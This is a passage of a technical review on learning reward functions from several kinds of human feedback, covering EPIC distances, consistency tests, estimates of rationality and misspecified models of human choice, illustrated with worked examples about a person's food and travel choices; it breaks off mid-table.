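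They also prove that even unlimited feedback of every type can leave the reward function ambiguous if it all comes from one environment. They generated 200 small grid layouts and found that demonstrations narrowed the possible reward functions sharply in some and hardly at all in others. A researcher who collected Alice's demonstrations in one city and her comparisons in another could therefore get different estimates partly because she faced different trade-offs in the two cities.

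### Measuring the distance between reward functions

Finding every reward function that fits is rarely practical when the reward function is a large neural network. Researchers may instead learn one reward function from each feedback type and want to know how far apart they are. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). EPIC is named for ignoring changes to a reward function that never affect which policy (rule for choosing actions) is best.

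The calculation begins by removing any shaping. Let M(s) be the average reward for leaving state s, over actions and next states drawn at random, and let m be the average of M over all states. EPIC replaces each step's reward with:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · M(s′) − M(s) − γ · m

Raising the café's potential lowers the reward for every step out of the café, but it lowers the café's average by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. The same happens for steps into the café. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a chosen sample of steps, and turns it into a distance:

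D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated reward functions, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Adding a constant to a reward function or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the correlation, so it doesn't change the EPIC distance either. Shaping doesn't change the distance, so Alice's R₁ and R₂ are at distance 0 if the shaping formula holds for every step. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that EPIC is a pseudometric, which, unlike an ordinary distance, can be 0 between two different things.

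Gleave and colleagues prove that when the EPIC distance between two reward functions is small, following the best policy for one loses little reward under the other, provided that the sampled steps cover what the best policy for each would do. The distance can also reveal a difference that doesn't show in behaviour. In one of their examples, two reward functions for a small grid are 0.27 apart, although they lead to the same route when every move succeeds. If the ground is slippery, one of them leads to a detour away from a cliff.

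A large distance is weaker evidence, because EPIC compares two reward functions and ignores the others that fit the feedback equally well. If Alice's booking is treated as a single decision and the four flights are weighted equally, the compatible estimates w = 0.5 and w = 5 are 0.91 apart, close to the maximum. The estimate w = 1.3 fits her booking but not her statement about the shortest flight, and w = 3 fits the statement but not the booking, yet these estimates from conflicting feedback are only 0.32 apart.

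EPIC can also be above 0 when two reward functions rank all policies identically. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) note in *STARC* that EPIC counts the redistribution of reward between an action's possible outcomes as a difference, as in the example of the café that has cake half the time. They propose distances that ignore this redistribution, but calculating them requires knowing how the environment behaves. Gleave and colleagues deliberately avoided that requirement so that EPIC would stay meaningful if the environment changed. Whether the café example should count as a difference depends on whether the café might change its stock.

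The measured distance between two reward functions also depends on the steps used to compare them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC evaluates learned reward functions on steps unlike any in their training data, where their values are inaccurate. But leaving out unusual steps can hide a real difference. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function that matched the true one except for a larger reward at a false goal. Its distance from the true one was 0.017 on steps from random movement, which rarely reached the false goal, and 0.40 on a mixture of random and expert movement.

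"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" shows in its main experiment that two learned reward functions can be far apart even when the underlying values are the same. A simulated object had to get round a wall to reach a goal, and one known reward function generated all the training data. Measured on steps from random movement, the EPIC distance from the true reward function was 0.07 for the reward function learned from comparisons, and 0.57 and 0.78 for two versions learned from demonstrations. Because EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, the comparison-based reward function must have been at least 0.50 from either demonstration-based one.

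Because of that gap, new agents trained on the demonstration-based reward functions performed badly, even though the agents that had learned alongside those functions performed well. Gleave and colleagues think the learned rewards were reasonable for the steps the original agents took but not for the steps a beginner would take. A researcher who saw only the distance might have concluded that the demonstrator and the person making the comparisons wanted different things.

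### How different the results can be when the values are the same

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* provides a broader baseline by simulating six feedback types in ten environments: six in which a simulated body learns to move, one with a robot arm and three with highway driving. All the feedback in each environment was based on one known reward function.

The study used short stretches of behaviour from agents at different stages of training. Each stretch's total reward determined its rating from 1 to 10, and the difference between two totals determined each comparison. Descriptions gave the average reward for a group of similar situations and actions, and descriptive preferences compared two groups. Expert agents provided demonstrations and corrections by acting from the same starting states. Each dataset contained 10,000 stretches or groups, and the main experiments added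 no deliberate errors.

The researchers then correlated the learned reward functions with the true one on separate data. In the six movement environments, most feedback types gave a high correlation, but demonstrations and corrections gave a lower one. The researchers attribute the difference to the experts, since demonstrations and corrections depend on what an expert agent does, while the other four types come directly from the true reward. The experts were imperfect, and in one walking environment the four experts' scores ranged from 3,717 to 5,860.

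The training method may also have contributed. The program treated each demonstration as better than random behaviour, so a reward function could do well in training by separating the two, without ranking the behaviour in between. Part of the gap may be harmless, because ordinary correlation ignores differences in scale and constants but, unlike EPIC, still counts differences due to shaping.

Across environments, the correlation was only weakly related to how well an agent trained on the learned reward function performed. With a simulated humanoid, agents came close to expert performance despite low correlations, particularly when the reward function came from demonstrations. With a four-legged "ant", the correlation was high but the agents fell short of expert performance.

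These results make it risky to conclude from a gap between demonstrations and comparisons that a person's values differ between the two. To judge the size of such a gap, a researcher can simulate both types of feedback from a single reward function, run the same learning programs on them, and see how far apart the results usually fall. The simulation needs realistic errors because noise affects the feedback types unequally. In this study, noise lowered the correlation with the truth more for ratings and comparisons than for descriptions. The simulated demonstrators also need to be as imperfect as the people who supplied the real demonstrations, or the simulation will underestimate the expected gap.

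## Testing whether one reward function explains all the feedback

The flight example showed a clear conflict only because it assumed that Alice made no errors. Real people make errors, so researchers have to test whether one reward function explains all the feedback about as well as a separate reward function for each type would.

Suppose a program has records of 20 lunches at which Alice could choose cake or toast, and she chose cake at 18. It also has 20 comparisons in which an app asked her which of the two foods she preferred, and she picked cake in only 4. Suppose all 40 choices are independent.

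### Predicting one feedback type from another

Cross-prediction means using a reward function inferred from one feedback type to predict feedback of another type. A researcher could fit a reward function to Alice's lunches, use the human model for comparisons to turn it into predictions, and count how many of the 20 comparisons it predicts correctly. The comparisons must not be used in the fitting. Because the lunches favour cake, this reward function predicts cake every time and is right 4 times out of 20.

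To interpret that score, the researcher needs to know how predictable the comparisons are. One way to find out is to fit a second reward function to 16 of the comparisons, predict the remaining 4, and repeat until every comparison has been predicted once. This second reward function always predicts toast and gets 16 out of 20 right. Alice's comparisons are therefore quite predictable, but the reward function fitted to her lunches predicts them worse than a coin toss would. If the second reward function had also scored about 50%, her answers would have been too erratic to predict, and the first one's failure would not be evidence of a conflict.

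Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment in effect tested how well people's words predict their choices. Written instructions improved the language model's accuracy about two thirds as much as earlier choices did, compared with knowing nothing about the person. The agents were language models with no explicit reward function, so some of the shortfall may come from how the model interpreted the instructions.

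A reward function can also predict the right options with too much confidence, for example because Alice answers the app more carelessly than she picks her lunch. The researcher can check this by re-estimating β on a few comparisons while keeping the reward function fixed. If the predicted probabilities then match her answers, the two feedback types differ only in how reliable they are.

Some predictions fail because several reward functions fit the demonstrations, not because the feedback conflicts. For example, Alice's flight booking fits both w = 0.5 and w = 1 dollars per hour, but only w = 1 correctly predicts her comparison. It is safer to test every reward function that fits the demonstrations, and to count a conflict only when all of them predict wrongly. Alice's remark about the shortest flight still conflicts with her booking by this stricter standard.

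Easy test questions cause the opposite problem. If every comparison is between a cheap, short flight and an expensive, long one, any positive w predicts the answers, so even a badly wrong reward function passes. Comparisons are most useful for cross-prediction when the candidate reward functions predict different answers.

### Comparing one reward function with several

A likelihood-ratio test measures how much better all the feedback fits when each type has its own reward function than when all types share one. This requires a likelihood for each type. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives likelihoods for both comparisons and demonstrations. It notes that many reward functions usually maximise the likelihood of comparisons equally well, but that fixing the reward of one reference action can leave a single best one. In Alice's case, we can fix the reward for toast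 at 0 and estimate only the reward for cake.

The test compares log-likelihoods. A log-likelihood is the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to the choices Alice made, and the closer it is to 0, the better the fit. With one reward function and one β, the chance of cake has to be the same at lunch and in the app. Alice chose cake 22 times out of 40, so the best estimate is 0.55:

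22 · ln(0.55) + 18 · ln(0.45) = −27.53

With separate reward functions, the best estimates are 0.9 for lunches and 0.2 for comparisons:

[18 · ln(0.9) + 2 · ln(0.1)] + [4 · ln(0.2) + 16 · ln(0.8)] = −16.51

The test statistic, twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods, is 22.0. Separate reward functions never fit worse than a shared one, because they can always be set equal, and they usually fit a little better by chance. How much better depends on how many extra parameters they add, which here is one. If a single reward function and a single β really produced all the feedback, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and would reach 22 about 3 times in a million. These figures come from the chi-squared distribution, the standard one for this kind of test.

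The result rules out a shared reward function only if β is also shared. Alice might simply be less careful in the app, so a fairer test gives each feedback type its own β:

| Model | Chance of cake at lunch | Chance of cake in a comparison | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward function, one β | 0.55 | 0.55 | −27.53 |
| One reward function, a β for each type | 0.90 | 0.50 | −20.36 |
| A reward function for each type | 0.90 | 0.20 | −16.51 |

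The statistic for the middle model against the last one is 7.7, far below 22.0, because the middle model fits best with β set to 0 for the comparisons. If cake has the higher reward, no value of β can make toast the more likely answer, so the best fit gives both answers equal probability in all 20 comparisons.

The chi-squared distribution is no longer a safe reference. It requires that an estimate could have moved in either direction, but here the estimate of β is at 0, the lowest value it can take. The extra β also gives the shared model as many parameters as the separate one, so the usual degrees of freedom, the difference in the number of parameters, would be zero.

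The researcher can simulate the reference distribution instead. In the fitted shared model, Alice has a 90% chance of choosing cake at lunch and a 50% chance in a comparison. The researcher generates 20 lunches and 20 comparisons with those probabilities, fits both models to them, records the statistic, and repeats this thousands of times. This example is small enough to calculate the result exactly, and about 6 in 1,000 simulated datasets would give a statistic of 7.7 or more. That is still good evidence against a shared reward function, but much weaker than before.

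### How a flexible β can hide a conflict

In the middle model, the program infers a reward function that favours cake, and it ignores everything Alice told the app. It keeps the evidence from her lunch choices only because 18 out of 20 is more lopsided than 16 out of 20. If she gives in to temptation at lunch but answers the app thoughtfully, the program has discarded the better evidence.

The test can miss a milder conflict if each type of feedback has its own β. Suppose Alice had picked cake in 11 of the 20 comparisons. With a single β, the statistic would be 6.5, which is still suspicious. With a β for each type, it would be 0, because a low β for comparisons would explain her answers. The test cannot show whether she was careless or the app's wording pushed her towards toast and nearly cancelled her preference for cake.

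A strong pattern can look like noise. Suppose Alice picked toast over cake in 9 of 10 comparisons before lunch, then cake over toast in 9 of 10 after lunch. She picked each 10 times in total, so the best estimate of β is again 0, even though the time of day predicts 18 of her 20 answers.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports that estimating β still improves the inferred reward function when people's errors are systematic, because a lower β makes the program less confident in misleading feedback. But a low β is hard to interpret, since either bias or carelessness can produce it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) finds a related problem in models that let the noise level vary. The noise level becomes indistinguishable from the difference in reward unless the researcher restricts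 the form it can take.

The test is more useful when the reward function involves several trade-offs. A reward function for flights has one weight for price and one for hours, and β multiplies both, so it leaves their ratio w unchanged. If Alice's bookings point to w = 0.8 and her comparisons to w = 5, changing β cannot make the two ratios agree, and can only hide the difference by treating one feedback type as mostly noise. With k weights and two feedback types, separate reward functions have 2k adjustable numbers, while a shared one with a β for each type has k + 1. The difference, k − 1, is the number of independent ratios on which the two types can conflict. In the cake example k is 1, so there is no ratio to compare, and the test can detect a conflict only because the two types indicate opposite food preferences.

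The fitting procedure can also create an apparent conflict. "Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback" proves that estimating the reward weights with the noise fixed, or the noise with the weights fixed, is a well-behaved problem, but that estimating both together generally is not. A search may therefore stop before it reaches the best fit. If that happens with the shared model, the statistic will be too high. Starting the search from several different points reduces this risk.

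### The same problem in economics

Economists and transport researchers were comparing what people say with what they do long before AI researchers took up the question. They call purchases and other real choices revealed preferences, and answers to hypothetical questions stated preferences. Pooling the two is attractive because sales records cover only existing products, while surveys can also cover hypothetical ones, such as a cheap electric car with a range of 500 miles.

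Researchers who pool the data have to allow for different amounts of noise in surveys and in shops. In a widely used test that Swait and Louviere proposed in 1993, researchers first check whether both kinds of data could come from the same preference weights when their scales are allowed to differ, where scale plays the role of β. Only if they could do researchers check whether the scales are also equal. Researchers can also express every weight in money, as w does for an hour of flying, so that the scale cancels out. For feedback that isn't a choice, they also need a suitable likelihood. Conlon, Dellaert and van Soest (2000), for example, combined yoghurt choices with ratings by the same people, using a choice model for the choices and a model of ordered categories for the ratings.

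Helveston, Feit and Michalek (2018), in *Pooling Stated and Revealed Preference Data in the Presence of RP Endogeneity*, simulated buyers with known preferences to see when the likelihood-ratio test works. In some simulations, buyers cared about something missing from the data, such as a car's styling. If stylish cars cost more, buyers seem less sensitive to price than they are, and so seem willing to pay more for every other feature than they really would. In some simulations, the survey answers also overstated or understated what people would pay. They generated 1,000 pairs of datasets for each situation and set the test to reject a sound model about 10% of the time.

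When neither kind of data was distorted, the test rejected pooling in 11% of cases, as it should, and when only one kind was distorted, it rejected pooling every time. But when both kinds overstated willingness to pay by about the same amount, it rejected pooling in only 12% of cases. When the distortions went in opposite directions, it rejected pooling every time, even though the pooled estimate was closer to the truth than either separate one. A rejection is therefore evidence that the data disagree, but not that combining them would make the estimate worse.

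The test also rejected pooling when the preferences were the same. This happened in 81% of cases in another set of simulations, where all 1,000 purchases came from the same set of products, as often happens with car sales in a single year. The styling of each car affected every purchase in the same way, so the purchases were not independent. Helveston and colleagues found that this distorts the reference distribution, so the test improves with purchases from more varied sets but not with more purchases from the same set.

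Alice's lunches could have the same problem. If she always eats at one café that burns its toast, and the program doesn't know this, 18 cake lunches reveal much less than 18 choices at different cafés would. The statistic of 7.7 would then be misleading even with a simulated reference distribution, because the simulation treats every lunch as independent.

Azevedo, Herriges and Kling (2003), in *Combining Revealed and Stated Preferences*, ask what one can learn when such a test rejects consistency. They combined the trips Iowans made to wetlands with the trips they said they would have made at a higher cost. The 278 households in their earlier working paper, *Ask a Hypothetical Question, Get a Valuable Answer?* (2000), had made 8.2 trips on average and said they would have made 2.7 if each trip had cost an average of 27 dollars more.

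The researchers fitted a demand equation to each kind of data. Requiring the equations to match lowered the log-likelihood from −1,114.4 to −1,127.6, which gives a likelihood-ratio statistic of 26.4. Allowing different amounts of noise reduced this only to 26.3, because the estimated noise levels were within 4% of each other. Unlike in Alice's case, noise did not help explain the conflict. An extra dollar per trip had less than half as much effect in the hypothetical answers as in the actual trips, and the estimated value of wetland visits was about $265 from the hypothetical answers and $100 from the actual trips.

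The working paper also tested two narrower explanations, that people had ignored their budgets when they answered the hypothetical questions and that the researchers had miscalculated what the actual trips cost. Each version of the test let one of these factors vary and required the rest of the demand equations to match. Both versions were also rejected.

Azevedo and colleagues warn that readers tend to interpret a rejection of consistency according to what they already believed. Someone who trusts real behaviour takes it as evidence against surveys, while someone who distrusts estimates of travel costs takes it as evidence against the data on trips. A third group expects the two sources to conflict because each has weaknesses the other can correct, so they combine the data anyway. A reader could also conclude that neither source is reliable. The statistic of 26.4 is compatible with all four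 views, and Azevedo and colleagues doubt that consistency tests will settle the argument.

An AI designer who checks Alice's lunches against her comparisons has the same freedom, and could limit it by writing down before the test what each possible result would be evidence against.

### A low β as a warning

Cross-prediction and likelihood-ratio tests need at least two types of feedback. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, describe a warning sign that can appear with only one. With a fixed β, as in the example of Alice's three lunches and one remark, Bayes' rule can hide the fact that every candidate reward function explains the feedback badly. Bobu and colleagues therefore have a robot infer β along with the reward function. For every combination of a candidate r and a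 value of β, it calculates:

P(r, β | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | r, β) × P(r, β)

The symbol ∝ means that the results must still be rescaled to add up to 1. If the behaviour looks nearly ideal under some candidate, that candidate and a high β become probable together. If it looks haphazard under every candidate, low values of β become the most probable. The robot signals a problem when the most probable β is below a chosen threshold under every candidate.

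As noted earlier, nobody can estimate β without knowing the reward function, because behaviour depends only on β times the difference in reward. The researchers therefore give every candidate's weights the same overall size. This lets the robot compare estimates of β across candidates, even though the estimates have no absolute meaning. The researchers suggest using a few simulated trajectories to help choose the threshold.

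In a test of the method, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's reward function had three features: how efficiently the arm moved, how close the cup was to the table and how close it was to the laptop. The method compared 19 ways of weighting them and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100.

When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right weighting with a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, a distance the robot had no feature for, no weighting stood out and the lowest values of β became the most probable, which gave the warning as intended.

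Two other tasks showed how it can fail. When the arm started from a different position, some people who were protecting their own bodies also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. In the other task, people tried to keep the cup close to the table. Lowering the cup at once scored best under the robot's formula, but most people brought it down gradually. A single demonstration could therefore leave the robot unsure even though it had the right feature, and only the 12 demonstrations together clearly identified the correct weighting.

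The researchers also studied physical corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it is moving. The full calculation was too slow for this, so the robot estimated β from how efficient the push was:

β = k / [2λ · (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here u is the person's push, u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of a push, and λ sets how much effort matters to the person. Pushing straight down moves the cup closer to the table efficiently, so it gives a high β, while a mostly sideways push that lowers the cup by the same amount gives a low β. In data from 12 more people, estimates of β were significantly higher when the robot's known features included the one the person was correcting.

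In a final study, another 12 people taught two versions of the robot without knowing how they differed. One version learned from every correction with a fixed β, and the other learned less from corrections with a low estimated β. When people corrected a feature the robot didn't know, the second version ended up significantly closer to the behaviour they had been asked to teach. When the robot knew the feature, there was no significant difference. People also reported that the second version learned fewer unintended lessons.

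Bobu and colleagues tested demonstrations and corrections separately, but the same idea can reveal a conflict between feedback types. Suppose the program considers two reward functions for Alice, one in which cake is 1 point better than toast and one in which toast is 1 point better. These are the values of β that fit best:

| Feedback | If cake is better | If toast is better |
|---|---|---|
| Lunches | 2.2 | 0 |
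| Comparisons | 0 | 1.4 |
| Both together | 0.2 | 0 |

With both types together, β is low under either reward function, which is the warning sign. But β would also be 0.2 for someone who barely cared what she ate and took cake 11 times out of 20 in each type. The first two rows show that Alice is different. She is fairly consistent within each type, but the program has to treat one type as pure noise whichever reward function it tries.

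Bobu and colleagues point out that when β is low, their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a mistake in the Boltzmann model itself. They see a bigger problem with flexible reward functions, which can usually be fitted to any single demonstration, so that a wrong reward function gets a high β. Large and varied sets of feedback make this less likely, because it is harder for one wrong reward function to explain all the feedback.

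### Tests of current reward models

Recent AI research has rarely applied these tests to feedback from real people. Most work that uses several feedback types, including work by Larian and colleagues, assumes that the same reward function explains every type. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) recommends collecting more feedback to narrow the set of possible reward functions. It also warns that a stricter model of human behavior can make the remaining uncertainty look smaller while increasing an error that nobody can measure.

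*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* comes closer, because it trains a separate reward model on each of its six simulated feedback types. It also averages the models' predictions to train new agents. In one simulated environment, the average did as well as the best single feedback type, and in another it did no better than a typical one. These results show whether combining the models helps an agent, but not whether a single reward function could explain all six types. That answer is already known here, because one reward function generated all the simulated feedback.

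The MAVRL system of Baur and colleagues learns one shared reward function from several feedback types, each with its own likelihood, including one for the moment a person stops the robot. This provides one of the two fits needed for a likelihood-ratio test. A researcher could get the other by training the same system on each feedback type alone, and then compare the two.

The standard test is unsuitable for most current reward models because they are large neural networks. A network with millions of parameters can fit almost any training data, and its parameter count doesn't give a useful reference distribution. It would be better to compare the shared and separate networks on feedback that neither has seen, as in cross-prediction. A shared network normally learns from more feedback, and that advantage could hide a moderate conflict, so the researcher should also train a shared network on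 a mixture no larger than each separate network's training set.

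## Tracing a disagreement to the assumption that failed

Once a test shows that no single reward function explains both Alice's lunches and her comparisons, a researcher still has to find out why. The expectation that they should agree rests on several assumptions at once, so a conflict shows only that at least one of them is false. With two feedback types there are nine assumptions. Four of them apply to each type separately:

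- the choice rule, meaning how the person turns the scores of the options into a choice (for example, the Boltzmann formula with a particular β and discount factor)
- the choice set
- the grounding
- the person's beliefs about the world, such as whether a shop is open

The ninth is that one unchanging reward function lies behind both types, which some researchers doubt.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the same difficulty in physics more than a century ago. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains, he argued that a hypothesis predicts nothing until scientists combine it with many others, so a failed prediction counts against the whole group. When Newton's theory of gravity gave the wrong orbit for Uranus, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated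 where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Astronomers later tried the same repair on Mercury's orbit and proposed a planet called Vulcan close to the sun. Vulcan didn't exist, and the orbit went unexplained until Einstein's theory of general relativity.

Both repairs resolved the conflict in theory, but only new observations showed which was right. A researcher can treat Alice's conflicting feedback the same way, by working out what else would be true if a particular assumption had failed and then checking whether it is.

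### A conflict with four possible explanations

Suppose Alice wants a snack. A kiosk one street away sells biscuits, which are worth 4 points to her, and a bakery four streets away sells cake, which is worth 10. When she is out walking she is impatient, and each street she has to walk halves a snack's value to her. The cake is then worth 10 × 0.5⁴ = 0.63 and the biscuits 4 × 0.5 = 2, so she goes to the kiosk.

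The program watching her assumes a discount factor of 0.9. If C is the reward for cake and B the reward for biscuits, and Alice makes no random errors, her choice implies:

0.9⁴ · C < 0.9 · B, so C / B < 1 / 0.9³ = 1.37

That evening an app asks which of the two trips she prefers. At home she does discount at 0.9, so the bakery trip is worth 6.56 and the kiosk trip 3.6. She picks the bakery, which implies that C / B is more than 1.37. No ratio satisfies both conditions.

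The program assumed the wrong discount factor for the walk. With a factor of 0.5, the walk implies only that C / B is below 8, and the true ratio of 2.5 fits both types of feedback. But the researcher doesn't know this, and changing other assumptions would also remove the conflict. Alice may not have known about the bakery, may have thought it was open only half the time, or may have picked it in the app to seem patient.

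Three follow-ups can separate these explanations. The researcher first points out the bakery before Alice sets off, and on another day also tells her that it is definitely open. Finally, at the kiosk counter, the researcher offers her either the biscuits or a 73% chance of the bakery's cake. Nobody has to walk further for the cake, so her discount factor makes no difference. If she goes by average reward, she takes the gamble when 0.73 · C is more than B, which is when C / B is more than 1.37. Each explanation predicts a different row of results:

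| Explanation | Values of C / B that fit | Knows about the bakery | Also knows it is open | Offered the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She discounts at 0.5 when walking | 1.37 to 8 | Kiosk | Kiosk | Gamble |
| She did not know about the bakery | Over 1.37 | Bakery | Bakery | Gamble |
| She thought it was open half the time | 1.37 to 2.74 | Kiosk | Bakery | Gamble |
| She answered the app to seem patient | Under 1.37 | Kiosk | Kiosk | Biscuits |

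The order matters because Alice can't forget what the researcher has told her. If she heard about the bakery and its opening hours at the same time, a change of direction would not show which fact she had been missing.

Follow-ups depend on assumptions too. Someone who dislikes risk might refuse the gamble even if cake were worth 2.5 times as much as biscuits, so a refusal is weaker evidence than an acceptance. Repeating the original walk and question would also help, because her wants may have changed between the two.

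Changing the distances can then show how impatient she is. Suppose Alice keeps accepting the gamble until the chance of cake falls to 40%, which puts C / B at 2.5. She walks past the kiosk to get the same cake from a stall two streets away, but not from one three streets away. These choices put her discount factor between 0.40 and 0.63, which rules out 0.9.

Moving both shops further away can test the form of her discounting. With a constant discount factor, adding five streets to both distances doesn't change her choice, because both values shrink in the same proportion. With hyperbolic discounting, her choice can reverse. If she divides each reward by 1 plus twice the number of streets, the kiosk has the higher value at the original distances (1.33 against 1.11), but the bakery has the higher value when both are five streets further away (0.53 against 0.31).

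### Demonstrations by biased or inexperienced people

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated what happens when programs treat people with systematic biases as Boltzmann choosers. They started from the standard equation for planning ahead, in which an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and altered one part at a time to produce eight kinds of imperfect planner. Some were short-sighted, some overestimated their control over events, and some expected good outcomes too often. The programs received the planners' behavior in 20 small random environments and used Bayes' rule to choose among 64 possible reward functions.

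Treating a biased person as a Boltzmann chooser could do more harm than ignoring the person's behaviour. A program that learns nothing gives the true reward function a probability of 1 in 64, but a confident wrong inference can make that probability much lower. In one grid, a short-sighted person headed for a nearby reward because a better one was too far away for them to consider. The Boltzmann program inferred that the distant reward could not be much better, the same mistake as in the bakery example.

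Even an imperfect model of the human helped. In many cases, a program that assumed the right bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann choice. Programs that modelled short-sightedness with the wrong formula also did better than those that assumed Boltzmann choice, for example when they used a low discount factor but the person really planned a fixed number of steps ahead.

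A researcher who traces a conflict to impatience should therefore correct the model of the demonstrations and keep using them. Chan and colleagues found that biased behaviour can be more informative than perfect planning if the program models the bias correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whichever reward function they had, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about it. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and their behaviour provided about half the information needed to identify the reward function. All the people in these studies were simulated, mostly in very small environments.

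More demonstrations of the same kind would not correct for a wrong discount factor. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a human model robust to an error if a program using it still infers a reward function equivalent to the true one. In later work, they prove that a human model is not robust to a wrong discount factor if potential-based shaping doesn't affect the behaviour it predicts, which is the case for the standard models of demonstrations.

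The café example from earlier shows why. Under R₁, Alice gets 10 points for going from the café to her desk and 4 for walking straight to her desk. Let R₃ give her 10 points for arriving at the café, −10 for leaving it, and again 4 for walking straight to her desk:

| | Café trip under R₁ | Café trip under R₃ | Direct trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.5 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 4 |
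| Discount factor 0.9 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 | 4 |

If Alice discounts at 0.5, she behaves identically under R₁ and R₃, so a program that watches her must reach the same conclusion in both cases. But at 0.9, she would choose the café under R₁ and the direct trip under R₃. A program that assumes 0.9 must therefore be wrong in at least one case, however many trips it sees. The same argument applies when the program is wrong about what people's actions lead to. Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even very mild errors in the human model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward function.

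Demonstrations can also mislead when the person is still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives the example of someone who tries several film genres before discovering that they like thrillers most. A program that treats every film as an informed choice will overestimate how much this person likes the genres they tried and abandoned.

A program that assumes only that the person gradually learns to choose well can find their favourite option but can't rank the others. To find the favourite, it can simply assume that the person's most recent choice is best. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a program that follows this rule loses at most 1 point more in total than the person loses while learning.

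If the person instead follows the Boltzmann formula, using reward estimates that become accurate over time, a program can recover the whole reward function from how often the person picks each option. Early, uninformed choices do little harm in the long run because they make up a shrinking share of the total. The guarantee is weak for options the person rarely picks.

Inexperience and impatience should produce different patterns of conflict. If Alice has just moved to a new city, her early lunches may conflict with her later comparisons, but the conflict should fade as she gets to know the restaurants. A conflict caused by impatience would persist, and would depend on how far away the restaurants were. A researcher can tell the two apart by fitting the early and late lunches separately, or by letting Alice taste everything before she chooses.

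### Comparisons that judge more than the reward on screen

A common way to collect comparisons is to show people two short clips of behaviour and ask which they prefer. The program usually assumes that people add up the rewards within each clip, a sum that researchers call the partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how good the decisions were. They measure this by regret, which is how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When every action has a predictable result:

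regret = V(start) − [rewards during the clip + V(end)]

Here V is the most reward someone could still collect from a given position. Suppose a van is five steps from its destination and each step costs 1 point. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in another, two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so a program that adds up rewards predicts that people will have no preference. The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so the regret model predicts that people will prefer the first.

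The researchers taught 50 people the rules and point values of a delivery game and collected 1,812 comparisons. They scored each model by its average log loss, where lower is better and guessing scores 0.69. The partial return model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 54% and 57% for people's actual answers, so even the better model left most of the variation unexplained. But when pairs of clips had the same difference in partial return, people still favoured clips that left the van in a better position.

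Such a fault can create a conflict between Alice's comparisons and her demonstrations even if she wants the same things throughout. The two models make the same predictions when both clips start in the same place, run to the end of the task and involve no chance events. A researcher can therefore repeat the comparisons with complete trips. If the conflict disappears, the program probably had the wrong model of how she judges unfinished clips.

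Rewording the question can also help locate the failed assumption. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught everyone the same point values, so differences between groups could not come from different rewards. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" made answers fit the partial return model significantly better than asking "Which path do you prefer?" did. A question about better decision-making moved answers slightly towards the regret model, but not significantly, with only nine people in each group. Teaching people to calculate partial return or regret had a clearer effect, although the regret training did not carry over to a new game. If Alice's inferred values change when the app rewords its question, the cause is more likely to be how she turns her wants into answers than a change in what she wants.

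*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a related error. In its example, a person also named Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, vegetables are a means to health, and an assistant that mistakes them for an end will serve more vegetables when it should look for healthier ice cream.

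Marklund and colleagues model people as judging a clip by its rewards plus the value of where it ends, with V now measured relative to the best achievable average. Suppose a program asks Alice to compare single-step clips from the same starting point but assumes that she counts only rewards. The starting point contributes equally to both clips and cancels out, so her answers depend on the V of the two places where the clips end. The program can explain her answers only through rewards, so it treats V as reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited data the learned reward function equals V plus a constant.

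Optimising that learned reward can be disastrous. In an example with the same structure as theirs, Alice's favourite cake is worth 20 points, queueing for it costs 1 point, and everything else is worth 0. On an ordinary step she has a 1 in 15 chance of finding the bakery open and joining the queue. She then gets the cake on the next step and has to start again:

| | True reward | Reward the program learns |
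|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | 0 | 0 |
| In the queue | −1 | 16.8 |
| Eating the cake | 20 | 18.9 |

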